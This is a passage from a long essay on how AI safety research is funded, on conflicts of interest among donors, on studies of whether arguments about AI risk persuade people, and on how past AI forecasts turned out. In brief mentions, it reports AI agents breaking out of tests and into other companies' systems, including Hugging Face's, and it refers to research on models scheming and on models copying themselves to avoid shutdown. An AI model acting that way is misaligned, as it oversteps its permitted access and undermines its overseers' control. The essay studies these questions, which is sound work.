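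Open Philanthropy wrote of both its 2019 and 2020 grants that it saw the basic arguments for and against funding MIRI much as before. But the amounts had grown: MIRI (2020) calculated that it would receive $4.38 million a year from Open Philanthropy, about 60% of its expected budget and almost nine times the 2016 figure. MIRI's new secrecy also left outsiders with less to check as the grants grew. In December 2020, eight months after announcing its largest grant, MIRI reported that the line of research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed.

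### Thirty million dollars for OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended giving OpenAI $10 million a year for three years, 60 times as much in total as its first grant to MIRI. OpenAI had asked for money for safety research, and the proposal also included a seat for Karnofsky on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy (2017) explained that the grant was justified more by the influence it would bring than by what the money would pay for. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than any group that only studied the risks. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week, and he and another board member would oversee safety and governance.

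Open Philanthropy chose to fund OpenAI partly because its technical advisers considered OpenAI and DeepMind the leading companies of the right kind. Two of those advisers, Amodei and Christiano, worked at OpenAI. They also lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The ties went back some years. GiveWell's *A conversation with Dr. Bruce Alberts on January 29, 2014* (2014) lists Amodei as GiveWell's scientific adviser.

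Open Philanthropy published all this at the end of its explanation, where readers could judge it for themselves. The advisers were assessing their own employer, though they were probably right about OpenAI's importance. Open Philanthropy visited OpenAI and talked to other laboratories and safety groups, but it described no outside reviews like those it had commissioned before giving MIRI $500,000.

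Five months later Open Philanthropy stopped publishing such ties by default and removed most of its old disclosures. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* requires staff to report ties internally before anyone approves a grant, but cites the privacy of staff and grantees as a reason for keeping them off the website. Outsiders have the least reason to go along with a conflict of interest, but under this policy usually only colleagues can see one and object.

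It is hard to say what the board seat achieved. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021. In November 2023 the board, which then included a former Open Philanthropy researcher, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but staff and investors forced his return within a week. A board seat evidently gave less control over the company than it seemed to, at least once investors and employees had billions of dollars at stake.

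### Other donors, other tests

Peter Thiel doesn't seem to have required anything like Karnofsky's review before he became the institute's best-known early backer. Karnofsky had guessed in 2012 that Thiel might be supporting ambitious technology in general, and Thiel's later conduct fits that guess. In lectures in 2025, Thiel described this century's Antichrist as someone who wants to stop all science, and gave Yudkowsky as an example. Yudkowsky's position had also changed by then, from wanting to build AI to wanting to halt it. Outsiders therefore can't infer much from Thiel's early gifts about whether he had examined the argument for Friendly AI and accepted it.

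Small grants raise a different problem, because a thorough investigation can cost more than the grant. In April 2019 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations from effective altruists, recommended a $28,000 grant to give copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* to winners of mathematics olympiads. They argued that the story had drawn many able people into the community and that medallists were exceptionally able. Critics on the movement's forum pointed out that anyone could read it free online. If the books led even one medallist into AI safety who would not otherwise have gone, they were cheap compared with a researcher's salary. The managers could have tested this by giving copies to a random half of the medallists and asking all of them a few years later what they were working on.

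The fund also had trouble staying independent of a larger donor. Open Philanthropy paid for the entire operating budget of the organisation that ran it, and the fund's chair, Asya Bergal, also worked for Open Philanthropy. Longterm Wiki records that she stepped down because of this conflict, as did the chair of a sister fund. Open Philanthropy then offered to add two dollars for every dollar others gave, up to $3.5 million for each fund. This encouraged other donors to give, but Open Philanthropy's money remained important to the funds.

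Jaan Tallinn gives much of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has the most elaborate procedure of any of these donors:

1. Organisations apply and say how much they could use.
2. Several "recommenders" each estimate how much good the next dollar would do for every applicant, and how quickly this would fall as the applicant received more.
3. They meet, argue and revise their estimates.
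4. Tallinn and any other funders make similar estimates of how useful it would be to entrust the next dollar to each recommender.
5. A computer simulates the recommenders taking turns to give away small amounts, always to the applicant each of them rates highest after counting what it has already received.
6. The funders look at the result, adjust it if they wish, and decide what to pay.

Suppose six recommenders control $1 million each. Five think a project is worthless, but the sixth thinks it is the best use of the next $400,000. A majority vote would reject it, while this procedure lets her fund all of it from her share. That suits a donor who thinks the best ideas often look foolish to most people. But an applicant needs only one enthusiast, who may be a friend, and the procedure can't verify whether any recommender checked the facts. Zvi Mowshowitz, a rationalist blogger who served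 as a recommender in 2021, wrote afterwards that recommenders had too little time to investigate and that the process rewarded applicants for asking for more money.

### FTX and the donor nobody checked

These procedures all apply to people who receive money. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, effective altruists learned that they had paid much less attention to one of their donors, Sam Bankman-Fried.

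FTX's Future Fund had opened that February, with money from the company's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and his colleagues. Beckstead, who had led the 2016 review of MIRI, ran it. The fund gave more than 100 people budgets to make their own grants, which spread the vetting among many judges. By September it had committed about $160 million. Two months later FTX went bankrupt with about $8 billion of its customers' money missing, and the fund's staff resigned. In 2024 a court sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison.

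Time reported in 2023 that former colleagues of Bankman-Fried had warned leaders of the movement years earlier that he was dishonest and untrustworthy in business. In August 2022 a pseudonymous critic from outside the movement complained in an essay that it had no good way of dealing with conflicts of interest. The critic's main example was 80,000 Hours, which had presented Bankman-Fried as a role model while depending partly on his donations. The essay won no prize in the movement's criticism contest, though one of the panellists recommended it.

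Neither warning was evidence of the fraud. A law firm's inquiry for Effective Ventures, the parent organisation of several effective altruist groups, found no sign that anyone there had known about it. Professional investors missed it too, including Sequoia Capital, which lost more than $200 million. But the investors risked their own money, while the charities also lent Bankman-Fried their good name. Effective Ventures later agreed to return about $27 million to the bankrupt company.

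Another case suggests that donors can be turned away. Open Philanthropy had arranged for Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, to provide $1.46 million of MIRI's 2020 grant. US prosecutors charged Delo that October over BitMEX's failure to guard against money laundering. MIRI updated its announcement to say that Open Philanthropy had dropped the partnership and that other funders had supplied the money, but gave no reason. A donor who provides a fifth of one grant is much easier to refuse than one who has promised most of a fortune to the whole movement.

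### How a public science agency does it

The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the basic research at American universities, usually sends each proposal to at least three outside experts. A programme officer weighs their reviews and makes a recommendation, which a more senior official must approve. Reviewers normally can't judge proposals from a relative, a business partner, a former student or supervisor, or anyone they have written a paper with in the past four years. A federal official who shared a house with two of an applicant's researchers would normally have to tell an ethics officer and stay out of the decision unless the agency gave permission to take part.

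By these standards the 2016 review of MIRI was respectable. Open Philanthropy used more outside reviewers than the agency usually would, spent far more time on it and published much more of what it learned. The OpenAI grant would have been very hard to approve under the same standards, because the person proposing to join the board was engaged to one adviser's sister and lived with two advisers.

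The agency's rules would be hard to apply in full to a very small field. In 2016 almost everyone who had thought hard about AI risk knew everyone else, and a donor that excluded all of them would have had to rely on people new to the subject. Expert reviewers also disagree a lot. In a 2018 study, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues gave 25 applications to the National Institutes of Health to 43 reviewers and found almost no agreement about which were best, though all 25 had eventually won funding, so the differences between them may have been small. Peer review also tends to favour work that established researchers respect, and in 2005 it would almost certainly have rejected Friendly AI.

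The Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition, made possible by a gift from Elon Musk, was probably the closest the field came to ordinary peer review. Researchers submitted proposals, and a panel of experts ranked them. Open Philanthropy sent representatives to the panel's meeting and then added $1,186,000, enough to fund all the proposals the panel considered strongest, according to its *Future of Life Institute grant*. Open Philanthropy thus let the panel decide which work was best. Now that hundreds of researchers work on AI safety, donors could do this much more often, with reviewers who have no personal connection to the applicants.

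### Shares in AI companies

By 2026 the greatest conflict of interest came from the main funders' investment in Anthropic. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, named as the main funders in Open Philanthropy's *Governance*, invested in the company in 2021. They have reportedly since moved their shares into a non-profit vehicle, so any profit should go to charity. That removes most of the personal gain, but a rise in Anthropic's value still gives their foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, more to spend.

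The foundation also pays people who investigate AI companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, describes a $36 million grant to Redwood Research. Redwood is one of two groups that OpenAI brought in after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if OpenAI and Anthropic go public as planned. Stan warns that independent scrutiny of AI companies will then depend on how highly investors value them.

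Suppose a foundation owns $1 billion of shares in an AI company and also funds an evaluator. If a damning report lowers the share price by 4%, the foundation loses $40 million, which is more than Redwood's whole grant. Even without orders to be gentle, the evaluator's staff know where their next grant comes from and may prefer to study a rival company or a less damaging question. A foundation with shares in Anthropic might gain from harsh findings about OpenAI, so the bias could be toward either leniency or harshness.

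Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy* defines a conflict as one between a person's private interests and their duties to the organisation. This definition doesn't easily cover the problem created by shares in AI companies, because everyone at the organisation could follow the rules while its whole budget rose and fell with the industry. The main donors can also make their own decisions. A commenter replying to Muehlhauser (username lukeprog) recalled that the donors' foundation used to approve practically every grant Open Philanthropy recommended, but said that the relationship had since changed and some of the trust had gone.

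OpenAI's charitable foundation has a more direct version of the same difficulty. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that much of its roughly $130 billion is a 26% stake in OpenAI, and that other charities doubt the foundation's independence. The foundation could hardly pay for research showing that OpenAI's products are too dangerous to sell without endangering much of its wealth.

A foundation could solve the problem by selling the shares, though it would give up future gains that it could have spent on safety. A cheaper measure is to pay evaluators several years in advance, with no conditions on what they publish, so that they can't lose that money over an unwelcome report. They would still have to think about the next grant, unless some of it came from donors with no stake in AI.

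## What happens when outsiders examine the beliefs

Open Philanthropy's outside reviewers judged MIRI's mathematics but not its reasons for fearing AI. Other people have since examined those reasons, sometimes for months and for pay. Studying the case should move informed people with no ties to the movement towards the belief if it spreads through good arguments, but should have little effect if it spreads through friends, mentors and employers.

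### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock co-founded, ran the first large test between June and October 2022. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, and the rest were experts on AI or other threats to humanity. Scott Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament*, published in Astral Codex Ten, describes the hope that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' judgement would together produce good estimates.

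Nobody can pay a forecaster in 2022 for being right about 2100. The institute instead rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say, and for writing explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

| What AI does by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Kills over 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
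| Leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38% | 3% |

The two groups had four months and a financial incentive to persuade each other, but few people changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, thought this would be puzzling if participants had been examining the evidence methodically. It is less puzzling if they were looking for confirmation, since they won't face embarrassment if a forecast for 2100 proves wrong. The people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

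This result counts against the insiders' account, but the experts were an unusual sample. According to comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruist meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, and those who stayed may have been especially open to strange ideas.

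The format was also a problem. Participants recalled teams of a dozen mostly anonymous users, hastily written notes, and waits of more than a week for feedback. Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments before and couldn't absorb them while answering a dozen other questions.

The estimates can depend heavily on how the question is asked. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction in odds instead of percentages, their estimates fell by a factor of about a million. Experts and superforecasters are probably less sensitive to wording, but they had seen a list of seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of them exactly 5%, which may have influenced their answers. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war, so part of the gap may come from how dangerous people think the world is.

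Participants who gave low estimates of the risk from AI still cared about it. When the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and much more discussion. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited 11 people who were worried about AI, starting with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

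The sceptics read a series of essays by Karnofsky and questioned specialists, including some from DeepMind. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp, and each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. They were estimating the chance that by 2100 AI would cause extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers:

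| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median sceptic | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Median worried participant | 25% | 20% |

Each camp's median estimate changed by about a fifth, which left the two medians more than a hundredfold apart. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4, not because of anything the sceptics had said.

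Each side could list the other's best arguments in much the same way the other side did, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result well. The sceptics thought killing everybody is hard and many things would have to go wrong in a short time. The worried participants thought AI was improving fast and nobody knew how to align it.

The two camps also agreed on more than the table suggests. The median participant in each was about 90% sure that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful mental work. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried participants put it at 40%. They differed mainly over speed. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

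The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried participants from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The worried participants were also more willing to trust arguments with many steps. Hanson and Yudkowsky had a similar disagreement about method in 2008.

The researchers also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. On average, learning the answer would only narrow the gap between the estimates of a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

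Some of this stubbornness is arithmetic. A consistent forecaster's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. A sceptic at 0.1% can't expect more than a one-in-ten chance of later reaching 1%, because a tenth of 1% is already 0.1%. Someone at 25% has more room to move. In one of the report's examples, a question has a 20% chance of bringing good news, which would cut this person's estimate to 6.2%, while bad news would raise it to 29.7%:

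0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% ≈ 25%.

The choice of participants also made a big change unlikely. The sceptics had already taken part in the tournament and still put the risk below 1%, and many of the worried participants worked on AI safety. Discussion would look ineffective if it were tested only on people it had already failed to persuade. Even so, people who work with their opponents on other subjects don't often change their minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated.

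In both camps, one of the most informative cruxes was whether the participants' own peers would change their minds, which fits the deference account. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that trusted peers would do so only if something surprising had happened. Following them is sensible, but it can leave a whole camp waiting for someone else to change their mind first. This applies to the sceptics too, since superforecasters are a small group who spend a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other.

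### An hour at Harvard

Newcomers change their minds much more easily. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then raised counterarguments with him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions.

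Of about 180 people there, 89 answered the survey both before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% to about 70%. The effect depended on how much they had already heard about the subject (the table leaves out one person who had heard nothing):

| Familiarity beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
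|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

Believers can point out that people who hear the case tend to accept it, and sceptics can point out that it works best on those who know least. The people who knew most did not arrive with higher estimates than the newcomers, as they should have if the argument moved them less because they had already taken it into account. This suggests that the effect of a first hearing may wear off.

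The evidence for this is thin. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title and answered the second survey just after hearing the speaker. Kestin and Soares report no follow-up survey like the one Alexander sent his readers a month after they read his essays.

### What experts say in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a three-year panel, LEAP, that repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's results from May and June. These can be compared with a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders, and the figures that *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports from the forecasting site Metaculus.

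| Who | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| LEAP's experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | Median 2% |
| LEAP's experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | Median 10% |
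| Metaculus users, 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction from AI by 2100 | About 3% |

The questions differ, so small gaps between the rows mean little, but the safety leaders' figure is well above everyone else's. A critic commenting on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* guessed that the kind of people invited represented about 30% of the thinking on the subject, and complained that they had been told to read influential memos before answering. A defender of the survey replied that many had probably answered before reading the memos.

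The researchers' 5% is far below safety leaders' estimates, but very high for a profession that supposedly thinks the idea is nonsense. Many of these researchers may have thought about the question for only a few minutes, since *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that AI experts often know little about the main safety arguments.

Superforecasters think AI will probably cause serious harm. In the LEAP survey, their median estimate of the chance of an AI-driven event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by 2050 was 70%, compared with 62% for the experts and 35% for the public. In the earlier studies, superforecasters doubted that serious harm would lead to the end of humanity. Their doubts deserve a little less weight now because they underestimated AI progress more than the experts did, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What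 did forecasters get right and wrong*.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to map the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists disagreed about what will happen and what will cause it, but rarely about current facts, so more facts about today's AI may not bring them together. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who puts the risk at practically zero, expects people to find countermeasures to each new danger, as they have before. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts it at 99%, thinks there may be no second chance.

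Some disagreements may also be smaller than the percentages suggest, because people with the same evidence may be answering slightly different questions. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die with a star on one side and three other sides that might have one. Someone who counts only the known star will say the chance of rolling a star is one in six, while someone who counts every possible star will say four in six.

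### Prizes for criticism

Donors have also paid people to argue against the donors' own views. The Future Fund's contest of September 2022 was the boldest such effort, because the fund published its own probabilities and tied its largest prizes to how far an entry moved them. Hadshar lists the fund's estimate of extinction risk from AI by 2070 as 5.8%, and its lower threshold for a prize as 1.4%. The median superforecaster in the tournament gave 0.38% for the risk by 2100. If the fund had deferred to the superforecasters, its estimate would have fallen below that threshold. FTX collapsed before anyone could learn what would have changed the fund's estimate.

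Open Philanthropy's replacement contest in 2023 offered fixed prizes worth $225,000. Six of the 135 entries won, and all six gave reasons to expect advanced AI to be less dangerous or to arrive later. Quintin Pope won one of the two $50,000 first prizes for arguing that human evolution gives no evidence that an AI's abilities will suddenly outrun its good behaviour.

The other first prize went to Basil Halperin, Trevor Chow and Zachary Mazlish, who looked at interest rates. People who expect to be much richer soon, or dead, have little reason to save, so lenders should demand more. In a standard formula,

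r = ρ + θg,

where r is the interest rate after inflation, g is the growth of consumption, θ measures how much people dislike uneven consumption, and ρ is their impatience, including the yearly chance that they won't live to spend the money. If θ is 1, growth of 30% a year would push the rate above 30%, and a 5% yearly chance of extinction would add about five points. Long-term rates in early 2023 were below 2%, so investors apparently expected neither. But perhaps most investors had never considered the question, which is what Karnofsky eventually concluded about AI researchers.

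To their credit, the judges gave the money to critics. They also said they didn't endorse every argument in the winning essays, and Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have published any revised estimates because of the essays. It continued to fund AI safety, and Transformer counts more than $205 million in grants since January 2024.

The 2022 criticism contest covered all of effective altruism, offered $100,000 and drew 341 entries. Its top prizes went to Alex Bates for examining GiveWell's cost-effectiveness model and to Jennifer Lin for reviewing Cotra's report on AI timelines. A movement can accept corrections to calculations like these without reconsidering its aims or its leaders.

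### Research outside peer review

Peer review is supposed to bring in critics all the time, not just for a few months as a contest does. Many AI safety researchers skip peer review and publish on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. Even professional alignment researchers must win the trust of existing members to join the Alignment Forum. The publication Transformer, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, reported critically on these habits.

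David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, has described the reasons researchers outside universities give for not publishing in the usual academic venues. Some say they are too busy or don't know how to write that kind of paper. Others give a much more worrying reason, that everyone they want to talk to already works with them. Outside researchers who study language processing have noticed the results, and complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network, keep rediscovering existing methods.

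People who study AI ethics, such as discrimination by hiring software, would be natural critics because they understand the technology and don't share the movement's priorities. But the two groups seldom work together. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller studied 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. If the fields were the same size and people chose partners regardless of field, the figure would be about 50%.

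Outsiders define "safety" so differently that a model could meet one definition and fail another. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, compares a 2022 White House document that included discrimination under safety with a California bill aimed mainly at mass casualties and huge financial losses.

Some insiders see the problem too. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 people in AI safety for FAR AI, a non-profit research group. Nine thought the field had relied too heavily on theoretical arguments, eight thought it was too insular, and four thought too many people adopted the views of a few leaders. Ajeya Cotra, whom many members defer to, said some groups had been too secretive about their results. Evan Hubinger defended the early theorists, saying they had no capable models to experiment on.

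All 17 already took the risk at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from MIRI was available to answer criticisms of MIRI. The complaints from the 17 are still good evidence of insularity, because people rarely exaggerate the faults of a field they have chosen to work in.

### Chimpanzees and scheming machines

In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared research on AI "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers don't want, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, had believed that his chimpanzee Nim was combining signs into sentences. After reviewing the videotapes, he reported in 1979 that Nim had mostly been copying signs his teachers had just made, and that Nim's longer "sentences" repeated the same few signs.

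Summerfield and colleagues saw similar weaknesses in studies of scheming, such as relying on striking anecdotes and describing models in human terms. In a passage that Transformer quotes, they noted that "a small set of overlapping authors" had written most of the papers, and that these authors already believed superhuman AI might be near. Summerfield and colleagues took the risk seriously and wanted better experiments.

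AI agents have since broken out of tests and into other companies' systems, so staged experiments are no longer needed to show that they can misbehave. Telling whether an agent had a hidden goal or was just too persistent with its task is harder and requires careful comparisons. Terrace's story is also partly encouraging. He was a believer, and he found his own mistake because he had kept the tapes.

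### The case for working this way

Researchers who avoid journals can reasonably argue that publishing in them takes too long. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. If advanced AI is close, a slow and careful paper may arrive too late to be useful.

Peer review in computer science is also unreliable. Reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and so many have chatbots write their reviews that ICML, a major machine learning conference, has condemned the practice. In 2014 NeurIPS, another such conference, had two committees judge the same 166 papers. Each committee accepted a little under a quarter and rejected more than half of the papers the other accepted. If they had picked papers at random, each would have rejected about three-quarters of the other's choices.

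Open comment threads can correct errors faster than most journals do. After the Forecasting Research Institute published its first LEAP results, forum users objected to how it had presented a question that asked panellists to predict other people's answers. According to comments under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it revised both its report and its forum post, and a critic called titotal published a full explanation of the error.

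But anyone could check how that question was worded, whereas readers can't check an experiment on a model they aren't allowed to use or a result that a company never releases. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides. Comment threads that no outsiders read also miss objections that only outsiders would think of.

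### What would settle the question

Researchers could separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of social contact by recruiting several hundred scientists and forecasters with no settled view on AI risk and dividing them at random into three groups. The first would spend 50 hours reading the best cases for and against AI risk, by writers given equal time and pay. The second would read the same material and also spend three months working and eating alongside AI safety researchers. The third would read about something else. Everyone would estimate the risk at the start, at the end and two years later.

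If the first group moved most of the way to the safety leaders' 25% and stayed there, argument alone would be enough to produce the belief. If only the second group did, the belief would come mostly from the network. If the readers ended up with lower estimates than they started with, that would be strong evidence against the insiders' account.

A much easier test will be possible by 2030, when the cruxes from the 2023 project resolve. The participants recorded how worried they would be if METR or a similar group found a model able to copy itself and avoid shutdown, and the researchers calculated how worried the participants should be if nobody did. The institute only has to ask the same 22 people again. If their worry has changed about as much as their own forecasts implied, evidence can change their minds even though eight weeks of argument barely did. If they have found reasons not to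 change their views, those views probably rest on something other than evidence.

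## How the predictions have turned out

The cruxes from the 2023 project won't resolve until 2030, but the dates of many older predictions have already passed. Anyone can compare those predictions with what happened, without reading the Sequences or knowing anybody in the field. If these communities check ideas better than other people do, their predictions should have been right more often.

### Forecasts from 1995

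In 1995 the Extropians' magazine published seven people's estimates of when various technologies would arrive. Reboil's *Extropy*, an index of the magazine, lists them as the science fiction writer Gregory Benford; Stephen Bridge, who ran an organisation that freezes the dead; Eric Drexler; the futurist FM-2030; the computer scientist Mark Miller; Max More; and Nick Szabo. According to Maxwell Tabarrok's *A double feature on the Extropians*, the questions included when people would have indefinite lifespans and when machines would consume asteroids and reproduce. Thirty-one years later, neither has happened.

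Drexler had made a similar forecast in *Wired* in 1993 (archived by Elon University). He thought trends in miniaturisation pointed to molecule-sized components around 2015, small enough to fit a million 1993 supercomputers in a pocket. A good phone in 2015 could match perhaps a few dozen of them, so his forecast was too high by a factor of ten thousand or more.

These forecasts test a way of thinking that was common on the early lists, which was to work out what physics allows and then guess how soon engineers would achieve it. Physics may well allow people to live for centuries, but that gives very little idea of when they will. The forecasts don't test Friendly AI directly, since they concern bodies and materials, and neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom was among the seven.

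Ray Kurzweil's record is similar. Volunteers who scored the predictions he made in 1999 found that those about 2009 were right about as often as they were wrong. In *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), they judged more than half of those about 2019 to be strongly wrong. A commenter there who had helped grade the earlier set thought Kurzweil had mostly overestimated changes in hardware and biology. His software predictions were generally much better, though some, such as glasses that caption speech, came true years late. The Extropians may likewise have been far too hopeful about nanotechnology and medicine but less so about AI.

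They had access to good advice on forecasting. Their magazine had published Hanson's proposal for betting markets seven issues before the forecasts. In 2005 someone posted to their mailing list, under the heading *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a passage warning that thinking in scenarios makes it "all too easy to mobilize support for far-out predictions".

### Yudkowsky's early forecasts

Ben Garfinkel's 2022 essay against deferring to Yudkowsky relied heavily on forecasts that had failed. Until at least 1999, Yudkowsky expected powerful nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would probably wipe out humanity unless something intervened. In 2001 he expected the Singularity Institute's small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, most likely around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel considered his other examples more debatable, including Yudkowsky's confidence, in the 2008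 debate with Hanson, that a single project could leap far ahead without much computing power.

Readers objected that Garfinkel had picked out Yudkowsky's failures and neglected his successes, such as taking AI seriously long before most computer scientists did. A selective list can't show how often Yudkowsky is right, but it can correct the impression of people who had heard only about his successes. Garfinkel thought these people were deferring too much to Yudkowsky.

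Some readers also thought it unfair to judge a man in his forties by what he wrote at about 20, especially since he had long ago disowned almost everything he wrote before 2002. This is a good defence of the nanotechnology forecast but a weaker one of the 2001 forecast, because the institute was asking for donations at the time. It doesn't apply to what he said in 2008.

A list of one person's mistaken predictions means little unless it is compared with other people's mistakes. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize. Their median answer was about 2054, but in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic used the company's AI to prove one of the seven, the Riemann Hypothesis. The researchers' date was about 28 years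 too late, while Yudkowsky's favoured date for superhuman AI was at least 16 years too early. The researchers were predicting a much narrower achievement, so the two errors don't show who forecasts better.

### AI arrived faster than most people expected

The most thorough recent comparison is Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, so he is evaluating his own community's predictions as well as his own. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most over the previous 18 months, while AI experts had underestimated it by less. The leaders of AI companies, whom many people accused of hype, were only slightly too optimistic.

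| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
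| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

The task lengths in the third row are how long the work would take a skilled person. Todd's two forecasts in the table were above average but still much too low.

Other forecasters did well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored a survey that asked how AI would perform by the end of 2025. The median respondent expected a top score of 40% on FrontierMath, and the best model got 40.7%. The median was also fairly close on tests of programming and computer use. It missed badly only on Cybench, a test of hacking, where it was 20 percentage points too low. Careful people could therefore predict AI's progress a year ahead. Todd's forecasters were mostly looking further ahead, and Todd said he had been unsure in early 2025 whether a recent speed-up would last.

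*AI 2027*, the scenario from Daniel Kokotajlo's group, looked extreme when it came out. By Todd's account, events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts he examined. Ajeya Cotra's report on timelines had much more influence on effective altruists, many of whom now think it put human-level AI too late. In *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project*, a discussion of what went wrong with the report, one reader said they had assumed such estimates were too early because people want to live to see advanced AI, but now thought the bias had gone the other way.

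Jessica Taylor argued in 2019 that the need for money and talent pushed people in the field towards dates that were too early. If that pressure existed, it did not stop the field's most trusted forecaster from predicting dates that were too late. Another reader in the same discussion found that correcting forecasts for people's supposed motives is easy to justify and often misleading.

Most forecasters were right that AI would have little effect on employment or economic growth by now. Yudkowsky's old scenario, in which a machine takes over soon after it learns to improve itself, did not allow for a long period when AI does hard mathematics but most of the economy is unchanged.

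### Agents that act against instructions

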